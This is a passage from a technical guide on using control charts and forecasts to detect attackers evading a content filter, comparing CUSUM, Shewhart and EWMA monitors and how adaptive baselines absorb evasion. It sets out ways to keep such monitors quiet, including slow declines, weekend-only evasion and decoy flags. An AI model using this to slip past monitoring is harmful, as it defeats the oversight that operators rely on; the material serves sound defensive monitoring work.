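A two-sided chart with a false alarm every 465 days therefore has one on each side about every 930 days. Dropping the upper side would let the operator lower h from 5 to about 4.4 and still have a false alarm only about every 500 days. By an approximation from the statistician David Siegmund, which Bourazas also gives, this would shorten the delay in detecting a fall of half a standard deviation from 38 days to 31. Setting k to 0.25, the best value for that shift, and h to 7.3, which keeps false alarms equally rare, would shorten it further, to 26 days. These settings would delay detection of the larger evasion only slightly, from the third day to the fourth if every day has exactly 5,890 flags.

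A wrong guess about the size of the shift delays detection somewhat, but the chart still works. Dropping the upper side is harder to justify. An operator who wants early signs of probing could keep it with a higher threshold, so that it raises few false alarms.

Errors in the baseline can do more damage than a poor choice of k. The run lengths in the table are for a known σ, but in practice the analyst has to estimate it. With a standard sample of 25 groups of four or five measurements, the estimate is too low about half the time, and more than 10% too low one time in ten. If the estimate is 10% too low, limits set at three sigma are actually at 2.7 sigma, and a Shewhart chart raises a false alarm every 144 days on average instead of every 370.

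*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* describes Gandy and Kvaløy's correction for error in the baseline estimates. The analyst repeatedly resamples the baseline data to gauge that error, then widens the limits until the false-alarm run length meets its target with 90% probability. In the chapter's example, with 100 baseline values and λ = 0.2, this raises L from 2.938 to 3.384. In the running example, an EWMA limit of that width would be about 384 flags below the expected count, and the 900-flag drop from evasion would still push the EWMA past it on the third day.

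### Why statisticians use the CUSUM as the benchmark

The CUSUM has a theoretical justification that the other two charts lack for this purpose. Its sum is a running comparison of two hypotheses, that the count has fallen by δ standard deviations and that nothing has changed. For each day, take the probability density of the observed count under the first hypothesis and divide it by the density under the second. With normal counts, the logarithm of that ratio is

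δ × (shortfall in standard deviations − δ/2)

The log-likelihood ratio is the amount the CUSUM adds each day multiplied by the constant δ, which is where the rule k = δ/2 comes from. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) explains that this logarithm is negative on average before the change and positive on average afterwards, so the sum stays near zero and then climbs. Resetting the sum at zero has the same effect as testing every possible starting date for the change and keeping the one that best fits the data.

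Gary Lorden, a mathematician at Caltech, gave the first optimality result. Much of his early work on detecting changes grew out of collaborations with NASA's nearby Jet Propulsion Laboratory, according to Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, judged a chart by its worst case: the average delay when the change begins at the least convenient moment, after the least helpful run of earlier data. He compared charts that all met the same minimum for the average time to a false alarm, and showed that the CUSUM's worst-case delay approaches the shortest possible as that minimum grows. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, then proved that Page's rule is exactly optimal on this measure. (Xie and colleagues note that the exact result applies to a slightly modified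 version of the recursion.)

A CUSUM can make false alarms rare with a modest increase in detection delay. For example, suppose a one-sided CUSUM with k = 0.25 monitors for a fall of half a standard deviation in the flag rate. Raising the threshold h from 4.4 to 8.6 reduces false alarms from one every 100 days to one every 1,000, and by Siegmund's approximation it increases the average delay from about 15 days to 31. The same reduction in false alarms on a one-sided Shewhart chart increases the delay from about 30 days to 208.

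The theorem concerns the worst case, so Bourazas slightly overstates it in saying that the CUSUM has the shortest average run length after a shift of the chosen size, among all charts with the same false-alarm run length. Engineers sometimes give a CUSUM a head start by beginning the sum at h/2 instead of zero. If a shift of half a standard deviation is already present on the first day, the head start cuts the average delay from 38 days to 29, while the false-alarm run length falls only from 465 to 430. The theorem still holds because this advantage disappears once the sum has drifted back to zero. A head start makes sense after a repair that should return the flag count to its old level, but it is less suitable after retraining, because a retrained filter has new error rates and needs a new baseline.

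The classical result assumes that daily counts are independent, that the analyst knows their distribution before and after the change, and that the change happens all at once and is permanent. Knowing the distribution after the change is the least realistic of these assumptions, because the attackers decide how large the change will be.

Worst-case delay is also only one reasonable measure. *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2011) notes that no procedure can minimise the average delay for every possible starting date at once. According to *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009), the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure is the best chart on a measure that averages the delay over starting dates. It is closely related to the CUSUM, but adds up the evidence for all starting dates instead of keeping only the strongest.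 Xie and colleagues cite proofs that the Shewhart chart maximises the chance of an alarm at the moment the change occurs. That should matter more than the average delay to an operator who would lose everything on the first day of an attack.

### Many charts at once

A single chart of all traffic can hide a complete failure in one part of it. Suppose the service in the example has 20 equal categories of traffic, each with 50,000 items and 100 attacks a day. If the attackers in one category get past the filter entirely, the filter catches about 90 fewer attacks a day. That drop is a quarter of a standard deviation on the chart of all traffic, so a Shewhart chart would take about 273 days on average to alarm. The category's own daily flag count falls from 340 to 250. If that count normally varies by 10%, or 34 flags, the fall is 2.6 standard deviations, and a chart of the category would detect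 it in about three days.

Categories in which attacks make up more of the flags give an even clearer signal, because false positives dilute the loss less. Splitting traffic by region, language, account age or type of violation can also help if the attackers who adapt are concentrated in some of the groups. If they are spread evenly, flags in each group fall by the same fraction as total flags, and the smaller counts are noisier.

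More charts produce more false alarms. A three-sigma chart raises a false alarm on 0.27% of normal days, so 200 charts produce about 0.54 a day, or nearly four a week. If the charts were independent, at least one would raise an alarm on about 42% of normal days. In practice, a holiday or a software release affects many groups together, so alarms come in bunches, which makes them easier to attribute to a common cause.

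To get one false alarm every 370 days from all 200 charts together, the operator would have to widen each chart's limits from 3 standard deviations to about 4.35. A Shewhart chart of the failed category would then take about 23 days to alarm, which removes most of the benefit of splitting by category. A CUSUM loses much less of that benefit, so its advantage over the Shewhart chart is greater with 200 charts than with one. With k = 0.5, raising h from 5 to about 10 gives the same false-alarm rate, and the sum for the failed category would pass the threshold on about the fifth day.

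Very fine splits also cause a problem, particularly for the lower limit. When the expected count is small, the binomial standard deviation is close to the square root of that count, so a category expected to get five flags a day has a standard deviation of at least 2.2. Its lower three-sigma limit is therefore below zero, and even a day with no flags can't cross it. The lower limit is above zero only when the expected count exceeds nine.

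A CUSUM can still detect a fall in such a category because several low days add up. ISO's *Control charts* (2021), the international standard for CUSUM charts, covers counts and proportions as well as measurements. For rare, independent events, whose counts follow the Poisson distribution, the allowance is replaced by a reference count between the old and new means, equal to the difference between the means divided by the difference between their logarithms. To detect a fall from 5 flags a day to 2.5, the reference count is 2.5/ln 2, or about 3.6. The lower sum adds 3.6 and subtracts the day's flags, so it falls by 1.4 on an average day before the change and rises by 1.1 on an average day after it. Because counts are whole numbers, only certain false-alarm run lengths are possible, and the operator has to choose a threshold that gives one near the target.

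## What if normal traffic has daily cycles, trends and correlated days?

The charts so far compare every day's flags with the same expected count, 6,790, but few services have traffic that steady. Suppose the service in the example still receives 1,000,000 items every day but averages 7,150 flags on weekdays and 5,890 at weekends. The average over the week is still 6,790, and the count varies around each day's own average with the usual standard deviation of 340. An ordinary Saturday now has as many flags as an average day after the evasion in the earlier example. Fixed limits of 5,770 and 7,810 would raise nearly one false alarm a week, mostly at weekends. A CUSUM with the earlier settings would also be prone to false alarms, because its lower sum climbs to about 1,460 over an ordinary weekend, close to its threshold of 1,700.

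Calculating the standard deviation from all the days together would give about 660 flags instead of 340, because it would include the difference between weekdays and weekends. The limits would widen to about 4,800 and 8,780. False alarms would almost stop, but so would detection. If the evasion began on a Monday, the count would fall to 6,250 and stay well inside the limits until Saturday. Even at the weekend, the chance of an alarm would be only 29% a day. An hourly chart has the same problem if it pools day and night hours.

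Growth in the number of users raises the flag count, which is a reason to chart the flag rate instead. But the rate can drift too, such as when many of the new users write in languages that the filter handles badly. If the rate rises by ten flags per million items each day, it will be 900 per million above its baseline after 90 days. An evasion that removed 900 flags per million would then return the rate to its baseline.

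A product launch can change the flag rate in one step. If a new feature adds 200,000 benign items a day and the filter flags hardly any of them, the flag count stays near 6,790 but the flag rate falls by 17%, compared with 13% for the evasion. Because a change in benign traffic can lower the rate more than an attack does, it helps to chart the count beside the rate.

Correlation between days is harder to spot on a plot. *Model based Level Shift Detection in Autocorrelated Data Streams* (Larsen, Stockmarr and colleagues, 2019) explains that it appears when measurements are taken so often that the same disturbance affects several in a row. The simplest model is a first-order autoregressive process, in which each day's deviation from the mean is a fixed fraction of the previous day's plus a new random shock. If the fraction is 0.8, a day that is 500 flags above the mean is followed by one that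 is, on average, 400 above it.

Such correlation makes neighbouring days alike, so the limits will be too narrow if the analyst estimates the variation from the differences between them, as Laney's method does. With a coefficient of 0.8 and a true standard deviation of 340, the method would give about 152, and roughly 18% of ordinary days would fall outside the limits. An EWMA also varies more than its usual limits allow, because high and low days come in runs and cancel less. With λ = 0.2, it would fall outside the earlier limits of 340 flags either side on about 16% of ordinary days.

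### Charting the forecast errors

The usual remedy is to forecast each day's flag count and chart the residual, which is the observed count minus the forecast. If the forecast accounts for the weekly cycle, the growth and the correlation, the residuals should be small, independent and centred on zero, as the charts require. Alwan and Roberts (1988) proposed this for correlated processes in *Time-Series Modeling for Statistical Process Control*. They plot the fitted values on one chart, so that an engineer can follow the ordinary movement of the process, and the residuals on another, to detect special causes.

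For a plain weekly cycle, the forecast can be two fixed numbers, 7,150 for weekdays and 5,890 for weekends. The residuals then have a standard deviation of 340 again, and the charts perform as they did before. If traffic grows or habits change, the forecast must update itself.

Holt–Winters forecasting is a common choice. It keeps a running estimate of the level of the series, its trend and the effect of each day of the week, and updates them with every new count:

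level = α × (today's count − this weekday's old effect) + (1 − α) × (yesterday's level + yesterday's trend)

trend = β × (today's level − yesterday's level) + (1 − β) × yesterday's trend

weekday effect = γ × (today's count − today's level) + (1 − γ) × this weekday's old effect

Tomorrow's forecast is today's level, plus today's trend, plus the latest effect for tomorrow's day of the week. The constants α, β and γ lie between 0 and 1, and larger values make the forecast adapt faster.

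For example, suppose that on Friday the level is 6,790, the trend is zero and the effect for both Saturday and Sunday is −900. The forecast for Saturday is 5,890. If only 5,600 flags arrive, the residual is −290. With α = 0.2 and β = γ = 0.1, this residual lowers the level by 58 to 6,732, the trend by 6 to −6 and the Saturday effect by 23 to −923. Sunday's forecast is therefore 5,826.

The variation can also depend on the time of day or the day of the week. In *Aberrant Behavior Detection in Time Series for Network Monitoring*, Brutlag handled this at WebTV, an internet service, by keeping a separate running estimate of the typical error for each point in the cycle. Alarming on every value outside the limits caused too many false alarms, so by default his software alarmed only when at least seven of the last nine values were outside them.

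Autoregressive integrated moving average (ARIMA) models are a broader family. They can forecast from recent values, recent forecast errors, or the changes between successive values, and the analyst chooses the combination that leaves uncorrelated residuals. Münz and Carle, in *Application of Forecasting Techniques and Control Charts for Traffic Anomaly Detection*, point out that fitting an ARIMA model accurately is difficult and requires a long record without anomalies, so they prefer exponential smoothing for live monitoring. An operator who already suspects undetected evasion has no such record.

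Regression works well when the operator knows what causes the variation. In public health, *Syndromic Surveillance for Influenzalike Illness in Ambulatory Care Setting* predicts the square root of each day's clinic visits from holidays, weekends and the time of year. It also models the correlation that remains between days, then applies a CUSUM to the residuals. For a filter, the known causes could include software releases and product launches. But a variable that switches from 0 to 1 on the launch date absorbs every lasting change that began that day. If attackers found a way past the filter in the same week, the regression would attribute much of the lost detection to the launch.

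How much a better forecast helps depends on the data. Tokars, Burkom and colleagues (2009), in *Enhancing Time-Series Detection Algorithms for Automated Biosurveillance*, added artificial cases to real daily patient counts and measured what share of these additions an algorithm detected at an alert rate of 1%. In the military clinics, each weekday had 16–21% of the week's visits and each weekend day only 3–4%. With a 28-day baseline, comparing weekdays only with weekdays raised the detected share from 62% to 77%. When the algorithm already adjusted for each day's total visits, the gain was much smaller, from 79.4% to 82%, because the adjustment had removed most of the cycle. In emergency departments, which had almost no weekly cycle, the same restriction lowered the detected share slightly because it filled the baseline with older days.

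Adjusting for the total can also backfire. The UK Health Security Agency monitored the share of COVID-19 tests that were positive in each of 316 local areas. In March 2021, schoolchildren began regular testing and the number of tests surged. *Adapting the Flexible Farrington Algorithm for daily situational awareness and alert system* (Simms, Charlett and colleagues, 2025) reports that the extra tests at first pushed the positive share down. When the surge passed about a week later, the share rose again and more areas received a red rating. The agency went back to charting the number of cases. A flag rate would likewise fall during a burst of benign traffic and rise again when the burst ended.

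### What the forecast absorbs

A forecast that adapts to growth also adapts to evasion. After a few days of fewer flags, it predicts fewer flags, so the residuals return towards zero even though the extra misses continue.

Simple exponential smoothing forecasts the next count with an exponentially weighted average of past counts. An EWMA chart compares this same average with a fixed expected count, so the gap grows as the average falls, whereas a residual chart compares each new count with the average, so the gap shrinks.

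The table gives the average shortfall the chart registers when evasion removes 900 flags a day. The example has no weekly cycle, to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Day of the evasion | Fixed baseline | Exponential smoothing, weight 0.2 | Autoregressive forecast, coefficient 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| 2 | 900 | 720 | 180 |
| 3 | 900 | 576 | 180 |
| 6 | 900 | 295 | 180 |
| 11 | 900 | 97 | 180 |

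With smoothing, the shortfall shrinks by a fifth each day, to 295 after five days and 97 after ten. A three-sigma Shewhart chart of these residuals has only about a 50% chance of raising an alarm in the first ten days, compared with 99% for the same chart with a fixed baseline. Smoothing affects a CUSUM less when the fall is this large. With the earlier settings, it would pass its threshold on the fourth day instead of the third.

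The chart can miss smaller losses. After the earlier fall in detection to 81%, the average shortfall in the residuals is 180 flags on the first day, just above the CUSUM's allowance of 170, and only 144 on the second. From then on, the lower sum tends to fall, and the chart will probably never detect the change, although the filter is missing 180 more attacks every day. Attackers could exploit this by adapting slowly on purpose, but a small loss can go undetected even if they don't plan it. Adding a trend term makes the problem worse, because the forecast eventually drops below the new level and the residuals turn positive.

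The autoregressive forecast, by contrast, sets tomorrow's deviation from the mean at 80% of today's, so from the second day on it accounts for four fifths of the fall and never more. Larsen and colleagues derive this pattern, in which the first residual contains the whole shift and every later one contains a constant fraction, here 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.

The first day therefore matters most. If the counts have a total standard deviation of 340, the residuals have a standard deviation of 204, so a fall of 900 is 4.4 residual standard deviations. A Shewhart chart of the residuals has a 92% chance of raising an alarm on the first day, compared with 36% for a chart of the counts. If the residual chart raises no alarm that day, its chance drops to about 2% on each later day.

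Larsen and colleagues use the known pattern to test each date in a moving window as the possible start of a shift. They estimate the shift's size by weighting each residual by the fraction of the shift it should contain. For a coefficient of 0.8, the variance of that estimate after m further days is the first day's variance divided by 1 + 0.04m, so the first day contributes as much information as the next 25 together. In their simulations, the method detected shifts about as well as a well-tuned CUSUM of the residuals and was more likely to identify the correct starting date. But correlated traffic drifts up and down for days by itself, so no chart can easily distinguish a small lasting loss from that drift.

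The advantage on the first day also depends on the change being sudden. *Assignable causes and autocorrelation* considers disturbances that are subject to the same inertia as ordinary variation and so build up gradually. If word of an evasion spreads this way, the daily flags might be 180 below normal on the first day, 324 below on the second, and eventually 900 below. The residual would then average −180 from the first day on, with no large first value to catch. A chart of the counts themselves can work better for such a change.

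In *Statistical process control of correlated discrete manufacturing processes*, Wardell compared the residual chart of Alwan and Roberts with ordinary Shewhart and EWMA charts and found that none was best in all cases. He judged the EWMA chart robust enough to recommend where building a time-series model would cost too much. The EWMA chart's control limits still have to allow for the correlation.

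Münz and Carle applied all three kinds of chart to forecast residuals from a regional internet provider's network, using seven weeks of traffic from 2006. They counted bytes, packets and connections every five minutes. Holt–Winters did no better than simple smoothing, perhaps because a daily or weekly cycle barely moves the count from one five-minute period to the next. (On a daily chart the weekly cycle is much more abrupt. In the running example, flags fall by 1,260 between Friday and Saturday.)

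The CUSUM and EWMA charts also did no better than the Shewhart chart, because the forecast turned lasting shifts into short spikes. One computer, very probably infected with a worm, raised the number of error-message connections for five days. The increase was obvious on a graph, but the residual chart detected it only after Münz and Carle narrowed the limits from eight standard deviations to five. Most of the alarms on total traffic came from legitimate downloads.

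### Keeping the evasion out of the baseline

One remedy is to leave a gap between the forecast's data and the day being tested. Public health agencies do this so that the early cases of an outbreak don't raise the expected number. Tokars and colleagues used a gap of two days, and *Simulation Based Evaluation of Time Series for Syndromic Surveillance of Cattle* used two weeks. With a 14-day gap, the forecast's data includes no evasion until day 16, so the chart shows the full fall of 900 for 15 days.

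Leaving a gap makes the forecast older and less accurate. Simms and colleagues report that the typical error was 40 cases a day when forecasting one day ahead and 103 when forecasting 14 days ahead, in areas that averaged 216 cases. If a filter's forecasts deteriorated as much, the standard deviation would rise from 340 to about 850 flags, and a CUSUM would need roughly ten days to detect the evasion instead of three. Flag counts are probably easier to predict than an epidemic, so the forecasts should usually deteriorate less. The gap also has to be longer than the chart's delay. Even a CUSUM tuned for a fall of half a standard deviation takes 26 days on average to detect it, and with a 14-day gap, the fall has entered the baseline by then.

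Freezing the baseline prevents it from absorbing the changes that the chart is meant to detect. An analyst fits the weekly cycle and the normal variation once, and nobody changes them without a review. This takes staff time and causes more false alarms as traffic grows or the product changes. Reviewers can also make mistakes, because the chart may look the same whether normal traffic has drifted from the baseline or the filter has started missing more. Before accepting a lower flag rate as normal, they need some evidence from labelled samples of passed traffic that misses have not risen.

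A compromise is to update the baseline until there is an alarm, then suspend updates. Münz and Carle suggest this, though their own system kept updating. Its limits depended on a running estimate of the variation, and after an alarm they often widened so much that a second attack could have passed unnoticed. Once updates are suspended, someone has to decide when to restart them, since a harmless launch would otherwise keep the chart in alarm indefinitely. A small loss that never causes an alarm still enters the baseline.

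The Farrington algorithm, which Farrington and colleagues published in 1996 for detecting outbreaks of infectious disease, reduces the influence of past anomalies without removing them. The UK Health Security Agency runs a later version, Farrington Flexible, every week. It fits the last five years of weekly counts with the model

log(expected count) = constant + slope × week + seasonal effect

and lets the variance be a multiple of the expected count, to allow for overdispersion. After a first fit, the algorithm finds weeks whose standardised residual is above 2.58 and gives each a weight of one divided by the residual squared. A week four standard deviations too high therefore counts for one sixteenth of a normal week. The algorithm then compares the current week with the refitted model:

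exceedance score = (observed − expected) / (upper threshold − expected)

A score of 1 or more raises an alarm. The count should exceed the threshold only 0.5% of the time if there is no outbreak.

Simms and colleagues describe a daily version used during the pandemic, when five years of history were no use for a new disease. It replaced the seasonal effect with one for each day of the week and used a 42-day baseline ending 15 days before the day under test. An area received a red rating if at least two of the last 14 days were over the threshold, or if at least 12 of the 14 were above the expected count. The second condition can detect a small, lasting rise that never crosses the threshold. Simms and colleagues could not measure how many outbreaks the system detected, because nobody knew when and where the true increases had occurred. Filter operators also don't know when and where evasion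 has truly increased.

The algorithm down-weights weeks with high counts because outbreaks raise counts. Evasion lowers the number of flags, so an operator would have to down-weight low days instead. Even then, a fall of 900 is 2.6 standard deviations, almost exactly at the cut-off. Random variation would make the drop smaller than the cut-off on nearly half of the affected days, and these would enter the baseline at full weight. A fall of 180 would hardly ever trigger the down-weighting. Once affected days make up a large part of the baseline, the first fit moves towards them and they stop looking unusual. With a 42-day baseline and a 14-day gap, they make up half of the baseline by day 36.

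### Changes that two windows cannot detect

Many monitors make no explicit forecast and instead use an earlier window of data as a simple prediction of what recent data should look like. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2025) identifies exactly which changes such a detector misses.

For a monitor of the flag rate, their theorem implies that, with enough data to make sampling error vanish, the detector misses a change if and only if the average flag rate is the same in both windows of every pair it compares. The detector uses only these averages, so it can't see variation within a window. For a detector that compares the full distribution of the data, the average share of every type of item must match in the same way. This condition is the same for any measure of distance that is zero only when two distributions are identical, so a better statistical test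 can't detect a change that the choice of windows hides.

The theorem gives a different blind spot for each common choice of reference window, where the recent window is always the latest *l* days:

| Reference window | Changes that escape |
|---|---|
| The *l* days just before the recent window | Any pattern that repeats every *l* days |
| A fixed window at the start of the record | Any later pattern that repeats every *l* days and has the same average as the reference window |
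| Everything before the recent window, starting with an initial period | Anything inside the initial period, if the rate then stays constant at that period's average |

If two neighbouring seven-day windows always have the same average, whichever day they start on, then the rate on each day of the week must be the same every week. Moving both windows forward by a day replaces one Monday with the next in each, so the averages stay equal only if the Monday rate changes by the same amount every week. That amount must be zero, because a rate has to stay between 0 and 1 and cannot rise or fall by a fixed amount for ever. On a short record, a few other patterns also keep the averages equal, such as Mondays that rise a little each week while Tuesdays fall by as much.

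Hinder and colleagues tested the theorem on artificial streams of 1,000 samples, each containing a real change. They used a recent window of 100 and reference windows that started at 100 or 150, and they built some streams to escape detection under a particular choice of windows. They ran each combination of stream and windows 500 times and recorded the detector's smallest p-value in each run, where a value near zero is strong evidence of a change. When a stream was paired with the windows it was built to escape, the smallest p-value was above 0.2 in about nine runs out of ten. For nearly all the other combinations, it was close to zero. The results matched the theory with one exception.

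Hinder and colleagues also put this blind spot to use in detecting a water leak. Leaks can be detected from pressure readings, but demand for water differs between day and night and between weekdays and weekends. They ran a detector with two neighbouring windows on pressure data containing a leak. With windows one day long, it did not flag the daily cycle but did flag weekends. With windows one week long, it mainly flagged the leak. They concluded from another run, with windows of six and a half days, that the difference was not caused by instability in the algorithm. The test covers a single leak and gives no detection or false alarm rates, so it illustrates the theorem but does not measure how well the method works.

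Seven-day windows also suit a filter, but a detector that removes the normal weekly cycle can hide any other change that repeats weekly. Suppose attackers evade the filter only at weekends, when fewer staff are on duty, and flags fall by 900 on each of those two days. The daily average for the week drops once, by 257 flags, when the evasion starts. That is only 1.4 standard deviations of the normal difference between neighbouring weeks. If the detector misses that drop, each later week looks like the one before it. Subtracting last week's count for the same day has the same flaw, because after seven days both counts include the evasion. Holt–Winters absorbs the change more slowly, because it updates the Saturday effect only on Saturdays.

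In theory, adding a second detector with six-day windows would catch the changes that the seven-day windows miss, because a series of daily rates that repeats both every six days and every seven days must be constant. But the six-day windows would also pick up every ordinary weekend, which the seven-day windows were meant to prevent. A frozen baseline with a separate expected count for weekends avoids this problem. The expected count for a Saturday is 5,890 flags, and the weekend evasion reduces it to 4,990, so a Shewhart chart would have a 36% chance of an alarm on each weekend day while the evasion lasted.

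## Can an adversary keep the chart quiet?

The average run lengths given so far apply when flags fall suddenly, by a fixed amount and at a time that doesn't depend on the chart. Attackers can choose when an evasion begins, how many attacks use it and how quickly its use grows. An operator who doesn't know these choices can't look up the detection delay in a table of run lengths.

### A slow decline

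Suppose that each day ten more of the 2,000 daily attacks get past the filter. The number of caught attacks falls from 1,800 to zero over 180 days, while attack volume and false positives stay the same. The operator forecasts each day's flag count by exponential smoothing with a weight of 0.1. After a few weeks the forecast is falling by ten flags a day too, and it stays 100 flags above the average count. (For a steady decline, this lag is the daily fall divided by the weight.)

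| Day | Detection rate | Average flag count | Shortfall from a fixed baseline | Shortfall from the smoothed forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 85% | 6,690 | 100 | 65 |
| 35 | 72.5% | 6,440 | 350 | 97 |
| 90 | 45% | 5,890 | 900 | 100 |
| 180 | 0% | 4,990 | 1,800 | 100 |

A shortfall of 100 flags is less than a third of a standard deviation. If the days are independent, a three-sigma Shewhart chart of the residuals raises at least one alarm in about 50% of such 180-day periods, but it would do so in 39% of them even with no decline. Counting only low-side alarms separates the two cases better, at about 45% against 22%, but more than half of the declines still raise no low-side alarm. Adding a trend term to the forecast would remove even the lag of 100 flags, and the chart would then alarm about as often as it does with no decline. Over the 180 days the filter misses about 163,000 more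 attacks than usual, and by the end it catches none.

A CUSUM of the counts against a fixed baseline does far better. With the usual settings (k = 0.5, h = 5 and a standard deviation of 340 flags), its lower sum starts to grow on day 18, when the shortfall exceeds the allowance of 170. If every count equals its expected value, the sum passes the alarm threshold of 1,700 on day 35, when the detection rate is about 72% and the filter has missed 6,300 extra attacks. Random variation would tend to trigger the alarm a few days earlier. A Shewhart chart with the same fixed baseline would have an even chance of alarming by about day 45.

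### The price of a fixed baseline

Benign traffic can produce the same chart. Suppose the filter keeps catching 1,800 attacks a day, but false positives fall by ten a day, from 4,990 to 3,190, as users gradually stop using a slang phrase that the filter wrongly flags. The CUSUM again alarms around day 35, even though the filter is working better than before.

If the operator investigates, finds nothing wrong and resets the baseline to the current level, the next alarm comes about 35 days later. At that rate the chart raises about five alarms in 180 days, when it should raise a false alarm only once every 465 days. Staff who have cleared several alarms will probably clear the next one quickly. If the cause is evasion, each reset builds the loss of another 350 catches a day into the baseline, which is then no longer fixed but adapts in steps.

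Drift in the other direction is worse. If false positives rise by ten a day while caught attacks fall at the same rate, the flag count stays at 6,790, so neither kind of baseline helps.

Staff can tell these cases apart by reviewing a sample of the flags, since confirmed attacks stay at 1,800 when only benign traffic has changed. An operator who needs an adaptive baseline can also plot the baseline itself. In the slow decline, the baseline falls by about 1,700 flags in 180 days, even though the residuals look almost normal. A fall that large is a reason to investigate, though it doesn't identify the cause.

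### How far attackers can move a baseline

An adaptive baseline learns from data that attackers help to produce. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out how much damage this can do to a simple detector of unusual network traffic. The detector represents each item as a point and rejects any point further than a fixed radius from a centre, which is the running average of the points it has accepted. An attacker can therefore send acceptable points that gradually pull the centre towards an attack that the detector would currently reject.

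How far an attacker can move the centre depends on whether the detector discards old points. If it starts with n points and keeps every point, i points from the attacker can move the centre by at most ln(1 + i/n) times the radius, so the number of points the attacker needs grows exponentially with the distance. But a detector that keeps every point is also slow to follow legitimate changes. If it keeps only a fixed number of points, n, the attacker can move the centre by i/n times the radius, with no limit on the total.

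One of the fixed-memory rules that Kloft and Laskov analysed is

new centre = old centre + (new point − old centre)/n

This is exponential smoothing with a weight of 1/n, so their result applies directly to a smoothed flag baseline. With a weight of 0.1 and limits of 1,020 flags either side, the baseline can fall by at most 102 flags a day while the chart stays quiet, but there is no such limit on its total fall over many days. A baseline that averaged a full year of past days and every new day would fall by only about 300 flags during the slow decline, and by day 180 the chart would show a shortfall of about 1,500.

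Kloft and Laskov found a much stronger limit for attackers who supply only part of the data. If their share is ν, the centre's average displacement never exceeds ν/(1 − ν) times the radius, however long they continue, because honest points pull it back. Using real web requests and 20 kinds of attack, they calculated that an attacker would need between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the attack. When they simulated the poisoning for one attack with a predicted minimum of 15.2%, it failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%.

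This limit doesn't carry over to a chart of daily flags. In Kloft and Laskov's model, the benign points arrive unaltered, but a daily flag count combines flags from benign and malicious traffic. Evasion therefore lowers every day's count, leaving no unaffected days to pull the baseline back up.

Their main safeguard has a similar problem. They propose restoring an earlier, safe version of the detector and suspending updates when its false-positive rate rises too far. That works because a centre that has moved towards an attack begins to reject ordinary traffic. A flag baseline that has fallen during an evasion causes no such side effect while the evasion lasts. They also suggest holding back new training data, for example for 24 hours, until there is enough to estimate the false-positive rate with confidence. This is easier to adapt, since a filter's operator could keep recent days out of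 the baseline until reviewers have checked a sample of the traffic it passed on those days.

### What a quiet chart still guarantees

When attackers know how a chart works, it should be judged by how much harm they can do without causing an alarm, not by its detection rate. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) make this argument in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* about monitors for equipment such as water pumps. Such a monitor predicts each sensor reading from a model of the physical process and tests the residual. In their early experiments on a water treatment plant built for research, a CUSUM-type test detected every attack they launched, but those attacks took no account of the test. They then assumed an attacker who knows the model, the test and the threshold, and who adjusts the attack whenever the threshold changes. The detection rate against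 this attacker is zero by definition, so they measured how much harm the attacker could do per unit of time without causing an alarm, and compared it with the average time between false alarms.

The type of chart greatly affects this measure. A test that judges each reading alone, such as a Shewhart chart, lets the attacker repeat the largest permitted deviation at every step. A CUSUM lets the attacker use up the threshold only once, and after that the attacker has only the allowance at each step.

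The same reasoning gives firm limits for the flag count. If a lower CUSUM with a fixed baseline has been quiet for T days, the total shortfall over those days is at most h + kT, which is 1,700 + 170T flags in the running example. The table compares this with the limits for other charts. The filter normally catches 1,800 attacks a day, so evasion can't remove more than 1,800 flags a day.

| Largest total shortfall with no alarm | 1 day | 30 days | 180 days |
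|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM, fixed baseline | 1,800 | 6,800 | 32,300 |
| Shewhart, fixed baseline | 1,020 | 30,600 | 183,600 |
| Shewhart, smoothed baseline (weight 0.1) | 1,020 | about 51,000 | about 321,000 |
| No chart | 1,800 | 54,000 | 324,000 |

A CUSUM that stays quiet for six months rules out nine tenths of the possible loss, while a quiet Shewhart chart with a smoothed baseline rules out about 1%. On the first day, a quiet CUSUM rules out none of it, because the threshold and allowance together exceed 1,800 flags. This is another reason to run a Shewhart chart beside it.

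Real attackers should fall well short of these limits. The flag count varies by about 340 a day for reasons they don't control, so they can't hold it exactly at the edge of an alarm and need to leave a margin. Urbina and colleagues expected the same of an attacker who controls a pump or valve but can't predict everything else that affects the sensors.

Their experiments support the ranking of the charts. In one, the attacker falsified the reading from a water tank's level sensor, and a deviation of 0.3 metres was enough to make the tank overflow. When the detector tested each reading separately, undetected attacks could spill a lot of water unless the threshold was tight enough to cause very frequent false alarms. With a CUSUM set to raise a false alarm about every 170 minutes, undetected attacks could not make the tank overflow.

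A better forecast also reduced the harm. When the attacker tried to make water dangerously acidic, the best model of the process delayed this by more than five minutes, and the simpler ones by less than three. For the filter, a forecast that halved the standard deviation of the flag count would halve the CUSUM's limits in the table for 30 days and longer.

### Flags are not misses

A limit on lost flags also limits extra misses only if the lost flags were attacks and no other flags have replaced them. When attack volume and false positives are constant, each lost flag is one more miss. In that case, if a CUSUM has not signaled for 180 days, evasion has added at most 32,300 misses, give or take several thousand for random variation.

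An adversary can get attacks past the filter without lowering the flag count, either by adding new attacks that look benign to the filter or by sending decoys to replace the lost flags. Urbina and colleagues describe an equivalent weakness in industrial systems, where an attacker who controls all the sensors and actuators can keep the residuals at zero while driving the equipment into any state.

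A tank's operator wants to protect the water level itself, so limiting how far the level can deviate limits the damage, but a classifier's flag count is only indirectly related to its misses. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes the same problem in fraud detection. When fraudsters imitate legitimate transactions, the monitored features can still match the reference data while the model's decisions become less reliable, and more monitoring of the same kind can't solve this.

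### How much a small evasion can cost

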